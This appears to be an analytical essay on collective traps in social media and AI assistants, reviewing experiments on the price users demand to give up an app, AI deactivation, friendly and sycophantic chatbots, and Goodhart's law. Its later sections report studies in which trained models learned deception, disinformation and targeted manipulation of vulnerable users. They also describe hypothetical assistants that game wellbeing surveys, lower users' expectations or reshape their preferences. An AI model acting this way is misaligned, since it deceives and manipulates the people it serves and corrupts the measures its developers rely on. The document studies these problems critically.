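A user is in the trap if she would need to be paid to quit the platform on her own but would choose for everyone to quit. On TikTok, 92% of users met the first condition and 60% met the second, so at least 52% met both. The same calculation for Instagram gives at least 32%.

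The prices also give an estimate of the cost of being left out. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to become the only student without the app, but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus, including herself, to be without it. She therefore valued a campus without TikTok $79 ($55 + $24) more than being the only student without it.

Students who did not use the apps already suffered this loss. On average, they would have paid $65 for TikTok users to leave and $39 for Instagram users to leave, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. These losses don't appear in a company's usual data, because people without accounts have no clicks to record and no subscription to cancel.

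The second offer suggests that Sunstein oversimplifies when he writes that many users stay only because other people are on the platform. Even when the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, about 70% of users on each platform still wanted to be paid to leave, and the average price fell by only 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram. The offer did not remove everyone a student might follow, because some of the others would have stayed and people elsewhere would still have been posting. But an agreement to leave together would probably be unstable, because many students would want to go back as soon as the others had gone.

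### Who took part and whether they believed the offer

College students and their peers use social media heavily, so being left out may hurt them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old. The participants were also unusual among students, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a study that might ask them to leave the platform. Among Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47% for all the Instagram users surveyed, so the preference was still common.

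TikTok users seem to view a month's break differently from permanent abolition. 60% would have chosen a break for the whole campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Some may have wanted a rest from TikTok without losing it. The experiment is better evidence about the break, because users' choices about it could have had consequences.

But those consequences were unlikely. On average, College Pulse had signed up just 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the study, far short of two-thirds, and the researchers never carried out a collective break. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may come close to deception. If students did not believe the offer, they could vote against TikTok to express disapproval without expecting any consequences.

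The researchers asked Instagram users how likely it was that enough students would sign up, and the average answer was 45%. Those who thought it more likely than the typical participant did would have paid $19 on average for everyone to leave, while the rest wanted to be paid $4. We would expect the opposite if people had offered to pay only because they didn't think they would have to, and the researchers conclude that their estimates are conservative. But the study didn't assign these beliefs at random, and students who badly wanted a break may have been more hopeful that it would happen.

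### Dislike of the platform

People might also vote against an app because they dislike technology companies or are tired of seeing others on their phones. The map apps were a test of this, because going without them should make people feel less left out than going without social media. Among users who preferred a world with the app, 14% of map users said they would feel they were missing out if they alone gave it up, compared with 41% of Instagram users. Users wanted to be paid $17 on average for everyone to give up map apps, so the question itself does not lead people to put a negative value on every app.

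But the price for map apps did fall by $32, from $49 when a student leaves alone to $17 when everyone leaves. Instagram's price fell by $53. If the $32 reflects a general dislike of technology or some effect of the questions, and the same amount applies to social media, then adding it back to the collective prices would make Instagram's existence worth about $26 to the average user, and TikTok's about $8. The evidence that other people's use harms students more on Instagram than on map apps is therefore stronger than the evidence that students would be better off without these social media platforms.

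The correction could also go too far, because a student who wants her friends to look up from their phones is describing a real loss to herself, even if it has nothing to do with missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed TikTok users about a month before the survey on map apps, so the two results are not a direct comparison.

Students' explanations only partly support the idea that they fear missing out. Among users who would have preferred a world without the app, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users mentioned this fear when asked why they still used it. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction. When asked how they would feel as the only person to leave, 35% of the same TikTok users said they would miss out, but 33% expected not to mind much and 17% thought it would do them good. Some of these users may have a self-control problem, which they could in principle solve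 without anyone else leaving.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. A repeat would be especially useful because some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together. They suggest that small groups of friends might find a collective offer easier to believe. Researchers could then carry out the offer and see whether the friends were glad they had left.

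### What serving one user at a time cannot fix

Suppose each student in the invented hall has a personalized AI that knows her perfectly and acts only for her. With ten others on the app, the AI compares −$10 for using it with −$60 for staying off, and keeps her on it. A different measure of her welfare would not change that choice, because she opens the app every day, would want $50 to leave, would feel worse if she left alone, and would still decide to stay after thinking it over calmly with all the facts. Eleven such systems would each make the best available choice for their own user, and every student would still be $10 worse off than if nobody used the app.

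On real platforms, the measures may give different answers about whether one person should leave, as they did for Facebook. But an experiment that pays some individuals to leave cannot detect a loss that falls on everyone. Those who leave and those who stay both live among users, so the loss cancels out when researchers compare the two groups' wellbeing. A company's A/B tests of its feed have the same weakness. To measure the loss, researchers would have to compare whole campuses or groups of friends with and without the app.

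Persuading users to quit one by one could make matters worse. The first student in the hall to leave the app loses $50, while the other ten gain $3 each, so the group loses $20. With these invented numbers, the group is better off than at the start only after eight of the eleven have left.

A system trained to raise engagement or WTA could also make the trap worse. If the app's notifications made absence more painful, so that a student who stayed off lost $8 per user instead of $6, each user's price for leaving would rise from $50 to $70, even though no student would enjoy the app more. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to do this. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, they note, and X hides full threads. They also suggest that notifications may steer users towards whatever they would most regret missing.

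To reduce the loss, a developer would need to ask users what everyone should have, as well as what they want for themselves, and then change something for the whole group. For example, it could let a group of friends agree on hours when none of them receives notifications. Shutting the app down for everyone would be much harder to justify, because even on TikTok, 40% of users did not choose a break for the whole campus, and some of them would have wanted a lot of money to accept one.

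### Whether AI tools could be a collective trap

A student might use an AI assistant for her essays mainly because her classmates do and the teacher grades them against each other. An employee might use one to keep up with colleagues competing for the same promotion. In both cases, other people's use would make going without an assistant worse, as it does in the invented hall. But an assistant, like a map, can also be useful regardless of whether other people use one.

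The existing surveys don't distinguish between these cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up their own use of AI tools, which is the first of the three offers. People who used AI for work wanted more, but they may have been thinking of the time it saved them, the colleagues they would fall behind, or both. Beyond social media, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 500 Americans hypothetical questions about luxury brands and iPhones, but not about AI tools. Among luxury brand owners, 44% would have preferred a world without those brands. Only 8% of iPhone owners said the same about iPhones, although 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year.

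Researchers could make the collective offer to a school class or a department, with AI assistants in place of TikTok. If people wanted money to give up AI on their own but would pay for everyone to give it up, that would be evidence that they were in a trap. But the result would leave out the effects on customers, patients and others who benefit from the work. A department might vote to stop using AI to compete with one another even if its customers would then wait longer or pay more.

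## Whether AI assistants and companions show the same split

One person can give up AI while everyone around her keeps using it, so measuring how her life changes does not require a collective vote. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. The users became slightly less lonely and saw more people, but their mood did not change significantly. Most of them used ChatGPT to get things done, so a wellbeing survey may miss more of what they gave up than it did for Facebook users.

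### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. As in the 2020 Facebook trials, the comparison group took a short break. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device, but it could not detect other assistants used on a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group kept to the rules.

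Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks off instead of one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD, not significant |
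| Time spent socializing | +0.13 SD, not significant |
| Emotional state | No significant change |
| General psychological wellbeing | No significant change |
| Time spent working | No significant change |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |

Average time spent socializing did not rise significantly over the two weeks, but the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day. Some participants said that without ChatGPT, they asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues, but only 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for this kind of help. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions.

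The lack of a detectable effect on emotional state is only weak evidence that mood stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but leaving Facebook in 2020 improved emotional state by only 0.06 SD. Two weeks after the AI break, the two-week group's emotional state was 0.08 SD better than the one-day group's, give or take about 0.14 SD, so the true effect could be slightly negative or more than three times the Facebook gain. The loneliness result is also imprecise, because the true effect could range from almost nothing to a fall of about 0.19 SD.

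Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. The two-week group had $80 at stake, while the one-day group had $5.71 and finished its break on the first day. About 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the one-day participants who dropped out were those whose social lives were improving, the remaining participants would look lonelier than the full group, and the break from AI would look more beneficial than it was.

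The extra dropouts made up about 12% of the one-day group. By a rough calculation, this bias could produce the whole effect of 0.10 SD only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. A difference that large is unlikely, but half of it would cut the effect to 0.05 SD. The estimates stayed similar when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout, although weights can correct only for measured differences.

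At the follow-up two weeks later, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD each. Neither difference had appeared at the end of the break. The two-week group also said they were using AI much less, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People who left Facebook in 2018 likewise reported a larger lasting cut in use than their phone records showed.

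### The users who would not leave for $40 a week

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for a study that required participants to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of these, 2,895 were willing, but more than half of them did not meet another requirement, such as using Chrome as their main browser. If everyone screened answered the payment question, 63% turned the offer down.

This share is surprisingly high, because $40 a week is about $173 a month, and on the illustrative curve for the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only about a quarter of AI users would refuse that much. The two groups differ, since the survey included people who rarely used AI. Some people may also have refused the $40 because they did not want a browser extension monitoring them. But the survey's offers were hypothetical, and Facebook users demanded three or four times as much when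 an offer was real. The refusals therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the survey understates what AI users would demand.

The entry rule also excludes the quarter of users who would refuse $173 a month, and on the same curve they account for about 88% of the mean WTA. The experiment therefore measured how leaving AI affects people who together hold about an eighth of the estimated consumer surplus. A programmer who would refuse $500 because her job depends on an assistant might also become less lonely without it, but she might spend the fortnight anxious about missing deadlines.

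The two studies are comparable in that both asked people to give up AI assistants in general, not just ChatGPT. But neither measured both price and wellbeing in the same people. The survey did not ask how respondents felt, and Zhao and colleagues learned only that each participant's price was at most $40 a week. They did not report how much participants would want to be paid to give up assistants for another two weeks, which was the most informative question in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

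Both the value of AI and the effect of leaving it may be growing. In a small survey in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median WTA of 52 cents a month, compared with $11.48 in March 2026. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not fall more among those who used ChatGPT more each day. AI may displace more human contact as people build their routines around it, which could also make it harder to give up. But early adopters may differ from other people, and researchers would have to follow the same users for years to distinguish between these explanations.

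### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out again). The two normally go together, but a gambler can crave the next bet while enjoying each one less. Engagement and WTA mainly reflect wanting, because they measure what people return to or refuse to give up. A mood rating after a session is closer to liking. If a product made people want it more but like it less, engagement could rise while mood ratings fell.

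Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether friendly chatbots have this effect. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change. Instructing a model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. The researchers instead altered its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

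steered activations = original activations + λv

The steering vector v is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and λ sets the steering strength. At λ = 1, the model's replies contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the relationship. At λ = −1, they were cold and formal.

The trial used five strengths, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model was given summaries of their earlier chats. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

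In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the impersonal ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People gradually tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the impersonal ones at about the same rate. Averaged over the month, they found the friendly versions no more helpful than the impersonal ones. Companies typically train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, so they collect those ratings when friendliness is most appealing.

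Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbot. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions and rose faster over the month, although most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. The friendly versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 6 points. A single session did not have this effect a month later. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but those with the friendly versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with the impersonal ones.

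The effects peaked at a moderate strength (λ = 0.5), and people reacted against the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 commercial and open models and found they were becoming friendlier. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so models were moving towards the strength that created the most attachment.

None of this improved people's health. Compared with the impersonal chatbots, the friendly ones changed emotional health by 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, and social health by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD. The trial therefore rules out all but very small effects on emotional health relative to impersonal chatbots, but this comparison doesn't show how friendly chatbots compare with having no chatbot. People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who had discussed policy.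 Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| Trend over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
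| Wanted it more while liking it less | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues see a sign of dependency in the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. But that figure includes people who talked to the impersonal versions. It is also close to the 25% expected by chance if liking and wanting were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall.

The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. Roughly 25% of people who used a friendly version came to want the AI more while liking it less, compared with 21% of those who used an impersonal one. That is one additional person for every 23 who used the friendly version. When the chatbot was friendly and the topics were emotional, it was one additional person in every 11.

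Access to summaries of past chats made little difference, which is surprising because memory is what personalizes many assistants. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without. They saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more like a friend, but they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their health was no different. Friendly versions without memory also seemed more personalized than impersonal ones, so friendliness may already create much of the impression that memory would give. Memory might matter more after a year of relying on an assistant than it did in a month of short conversations.

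### Flattery and the effort of other people

Making the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5 in separate tests, its score on a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy by itself, comparing a version of GPT-4o that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives.

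In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal decisions with an assigned chatbot twelve times over three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions afterward than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, against 0.56 for the neutral version). Their lower satisfaction appeared to come from comparing those people with the chatbot.

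In another experiment, a single conversation changed what people expected of others. The 592 participants described a problem, discussed it with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) than those who used the other chatbot, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

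Measuring mood would not have revealed the problem, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the versions. Measuring choice would have favored the sycophantic version. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Users had also given good ratings to the sycophantic update that OpenAI later withdrew.

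The three-week experiment probably shows flattery at its most harmful, since Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Advice on such topics can have consequences because people often act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. However, people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

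### Choices that depend on earlier use

A five-minute conversation can change which kind of support people choose next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

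A short conversation with a stranger changed people's choices more than a conversation with an AI did, although the researchers emphasize that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again. The share choosing AI rose from 68% to 70% among people who talked to the AI, but fell from 62% to about 46% among those who talked to a person.

A 28-day trial with OpenAI found a clearer shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Asked whom they would choose for discussing personal matters, people could pick AI, a human or both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

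A defender of revealed preference can reply that people were learning what AI support is like. Most had little experience of confiding in an AI, and after talking to one they rated its emotional support higher than they had expected to. But people who had asked for a human and received an AI were also more likely to choose AI next time, even though they mostly did not rate their conversations higher than others rated theirs with humans. If chance decides which partner someone talks to first, and that conversation affects which partner they choose later, the later choice is weak evidence that this partner is better for them.

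### Relief from loneliness

Several experiments show that AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or a person. It did not change significantly among people who watched YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. In a later experiment, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a formal assistant, mainly because people felt heard.

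They also followed people for a week. Loneliness fell after every daily session, from 36.6 points to 30.7 on average, and people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But the relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. A comparison group that only answered the survey scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, so the chatbot users' average of 36.6 before each session was no better.

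This result fits the finding that people became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks. An hour with a companion can be comforting even if a month of them leaves someone with fewer friends, just as the invented user can enjoy each video and regret the evening. A hedonist should still count the comfort, especially for a person who would otherwise spend the hour alone.

Whether AI helps also depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The comparison matters most for users who could easily contact another person instead.

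The longest study covers about a year but is the weakest on cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who still used chatbots intensively spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The estimated link was tiny. A rise of one SD in intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and one SD more time with people went with about 0.14 SD more wellbeing:

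−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

The study measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so losing friends could have led people to use chatbots more. It also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the survey platform.

A chatbot designed for wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from a randomized trial of Flourish, an app for students' mental health. Participants reported gains in wellbeing, and 58% of those who described using the app mentioned an improvement without being prompted. The trial doesn't show whether a general assistant would help, but it suggests that talking to a chatbot isn't inevitably harmful.

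### What the wellbeing surveys miss

AI most resembles social media where people's choices diverge from their longer-term interests. Users prefer flattering chatbots, though these make other people seem less satisfying, and they grow attached to friendly chatbots even as the appeal fades. The effects of quitting are less similar. People who left Facebook reported better mood but no clear change in loneliness, while those who stopped using AI felt less lonely, with no clear change in mood. Both effects are small, and the AI result comes from one experiment.

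It is also unclear whether AI is a collective trap. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents were willing to pay over 60% more for AI tools for their teenagers because of what other teenagers were using. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, they would pay $1.83 more for each 10-point rise in the share of local teenagers using AI. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, points out that competition can spread a technology even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban. But a parent might also pay more because other people's use convinces her that the tool works, so the rise in demand alone does not show a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues had stronger evidence of a trap for TikTok, because users would pay for everyone to leave.

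A larger difference is what people use the products for. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 84% of AI users looked for information, 55% sought practical guidance, 54% used AI for writing and 40% for technical help. People who used it for technical help or information also demanded more to give it up. Questions about mood and loneliness would barely measure these benefits. Someone who uses AI to understand her tenancy agreement or fix a spreadsheet may be no happier that week, but she has got something she wanted.

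The deactivation experiment shows how easily such benefits can go unmeasured. Participants spent about as much time working without AI as with it, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how much work the participants completed. If a report took three hours instead of two and the working day stayed the same length, another task went undone. The loss might appear only months later, in a missed promotion, or it might fall on a client, whom a wellbeing survey of the user would not count.

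Surveys can also miss harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that AI could slowly erode people's social skills without making them feel lonely in the short term. A person who stops asking her father for recipes may not miss the calls, because ChatGPT answers faster. Her father might miss them, but neither her wellbeing score nor the price she names for giving up AI includes his loss.

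## What happens to a measure once an AI is trained on it

A wellbeing survey that leaves out the father's missed calls can still give a rough measure of how his daughter is doing. It becomes much less informative once a developer rewards an AI for raising her scores, because training reinforces anything that raises them, whether or not it does her any good. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

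We can treat any measure of her welfare as a sum:

score = welfare + g

Here g covers whatever moves the score without improving her life, such as flattery or habit. Suppose a developer compares many versions of an assistant, and welfare and g vary independently across them on bell curves. A version with an above-average score is then better for her, but by less than the score suggests:

expected gain in welfare = gain in score × V/(V + G)

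V is the variance of welfare across the versions, and G is the variance of g. Among versions that people wrote by hand, V might be 1 and G might be 0.25, so 80% of any gain in the score would be a gain in welfare. Training tries far more kinds of behaviour than a designer would, including many that change only g. If that raises G to 9, only 10% of a gain in the score is a gain in welfare, even though the survey is the same. If the behaviour that raises g also does harm, the version with the highest score can be worse for her than the average one.

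### Models trained to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at this but also became less honest.

| What the models learned to raise | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Vote share | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
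| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, and a 188.6% rise can start from a small base, so the figures are a poor guide to what would happen on a real platform.

Personalization can also make the damage hard to see in average wellbeing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user ratings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If an assistant lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by one standard deviation (SD), the average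 would fall by only 0.02 SD, and a survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the change.

With real people, the pressure towards flattery looks weaker and more uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about which of two or more chatbot answers was better, and distinguished agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who needs correcting. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two collections and 1.5 points in the third. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

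How much human feedback rewards agreeable answers depends heavily on who gives it. When a user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to an open website that compares chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and examples carefully, and still use human feedback.

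Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model with an automated judge. They picked values that sounded kind, such as supportiveness and social harmony, but seemed likely to make the judge reward flattery. When the scoring rules emphasized these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rules played them down. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a larger effect from training for warmth, which raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs.

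The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured required no training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, while long but impersonal text in the same place slightly lowered it. A developer that tests an assistant without personal data could therefore miss some of the inappropriate agreement its customers will get.

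Ratings can also become less informative as people use the product. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, yet people trusted the models more. People are likely to approve of answers that make them surer of themselves, and if their approval is used in training, the next version will flatter them more.

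### How willingness to accept can reward dependence

A user's WTA for an assistant depends on the gap between her life with it and her life without it:

WTA = life with the assistant − life without it

Suppose we could score her life in points, each worth a dollar a month to her. At the start, her life is worth 100 points with the assistant and 60 without it, so she would want $40 a month to give it up. The table shows three ways to raise that price.

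| | Life with the assistant | Life without it | WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The assistant improves | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| Her skills or friendships erode | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| They erode, and the assistant gets worse | 95 | 40 | 55 |

Improving the assistant makes her 10 points better off and raises her WTA by 10. Eroding her skills or friendships leaves her no better off but raises her WTA by 20, so training on WTA would favor it. Training on WTA would even favor the last row, where she is worse off than at the start, over improving the assistant. Willingness to pay wouldn't help, because in this example it depends on the same gap.

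A system could isolate a user without planning to. It might answer so readily that she stops calling her friends, and training would reinforce whatever style of answering came before the rise in the price she would demand to give the system up. Ruan warns that a platform can make it psychologically hard to leave while making it easier to stay. Ruan also points out that estimates of consumer surplus based on willingness to accept (WTA) reflect any manipulation of the underlying preferences.

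Deactivation experiments have the same weakness. If researchers paid the user in the third row to stop using the assistant, her welfare would fall from 100 to 40, and they would credit the assistant with 60 points. People who never had it would still be at 60, so comparing her with them would give the correct figure of 40. To make that comparison, a developer has to choose a random group before launch to go without the assistant, since nobody can restore the skills and friendships that existing users have already lost.

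No experiment has shown an AI raising WTA this way, but in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots increased attachment without any detectable benefit to health. They also slightly increased people's reliance on the AI, by 2.7 points out of 100. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month, and it declined faster with the friendlier versions. The trial found no clear damage to participants' lives outside the chats, so it doesn't show that an AI makes the alternative to using it worse.

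Letting a skill lapse can also be sensible. Few people now memorize phone numbers, and they are worse off only when their phone dies. If the user has a 10% chance of having to manage without the assistant, making her life without it 20 points worse lowers her average welfare by 2 points. Relying on the assistant is still worthwhile if it makes her life with it 3 points better, because that raises her average by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't treat all dependence as harm. It has to find out what the user gets in return, which it can't learn from WTA alone.

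### How wellbeing scores can rise without a better life

An AI that talks to a user every day has many chances to influence how she answers a wellbeing survey. If the survey arrives on Fridays, the AI could save good news and compliments for that day. Suppose this raises her mood by 1 point on Friday but lowers it by 0.2 points on each of the other six days. Her survey score rises by 1 point, but her average mood over the week falls slightly. Asking about the whole week might not fix this, because people give extra weight to the best moment and the end when they look back.

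A developer can make surveys harder for the AI to predict by sending them at random times through a separate service and keeping the schedule out of the AI's data. These precautions work less well if each conversation ends with a rating, because the AI can always predict when it will be rated.

The average can also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose eight of an app's ten users rate their lives at 7 and two rate them at 3, for an average of 6.2. If those two quit, the average rises to 7.0 although nobody's life has improved. A developer should therefore keep surveying everyone who started, including those who quit, although they are the hardest to reach.

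Lowered expectations are a harder problem, because the user's answers can be sincere. Suppose she scores her social life out of 10, taking off 2 points for each evening with friends that she wants in a week but doesn't get. She wants three and has one, so her score is 6. An assistant could raise it to 8 by helping her arrange another evening, or to 10, with much less effort, by persuading her that one is enough.

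Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. It helps her order fast food, and she is truly satisfied. A survey would record a success, even though Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

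Good therapists also help people let go of expectations that make them miserable. A developer who banned all influence on users' expectations would prevent an assistant from telling a perfectionist that her work is good enough. Extra questions about a user's health, contact with friends and progress on her own goals could help distinguish helpful influence from harmful. If these stay flat or fall while her satisfaction rises, the developer has a reason to look at what the assistant has been telling her.

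### Preferences that the system helps to produce

Reflective preference seems better protected, but an assistant can influence a user's careful thought too. The invented user says on Sundays that she wants twenty minutes of scrolling a day. A feed rewarded whenever she approved of her own use could help her stop after twenty minutes, or it could show her posts for months about how healthy it is to unwind, until she calmly said in a survey that an hour was about right.

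*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) calls this kind of effect a manipulation externality, in which one party changes the process that generates another's preferences. An ordinary externality such as factory smoke leaves the neighbours' dislike of smoke intact, so we can still use that dislike to measure the damage. A manipulation externality changes the very preferences we would use to measure it. Ruan adds that an AI can faithfully pursue the goal a person gave it while gradually narrowing her ability to change that goal.

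Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise by letting the user's way of evaluating things change over time. They write R with a subscript θ for the value that a person in state of mind θ puts on what the AI does. A developer then has to choose whose evaluation counts at each step. If the user judges each moment as it happens, the AI maximizes:

total = R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + … + R_θₙ

In their example, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist and puts a value of −100 on being shown conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and values each further one at +100. Over n steps, the AI gets −100 once and +100 on each of the other n − 1 steps, for a total of 100(n − 2). If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone once there are at least three steps.

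This affects the defence of behavioural measures that OpenAI relied on after its sycophantic update, which is that a company should follow its users for longer. A longer horizon exposes some bad influence. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes users trust a site less, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives slow persuasion time to work. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where a user can change only once and permanently, changing her is always optimal over a long enough horizon if her average rating afterwards would be higher than any she could give unchanged.

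They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

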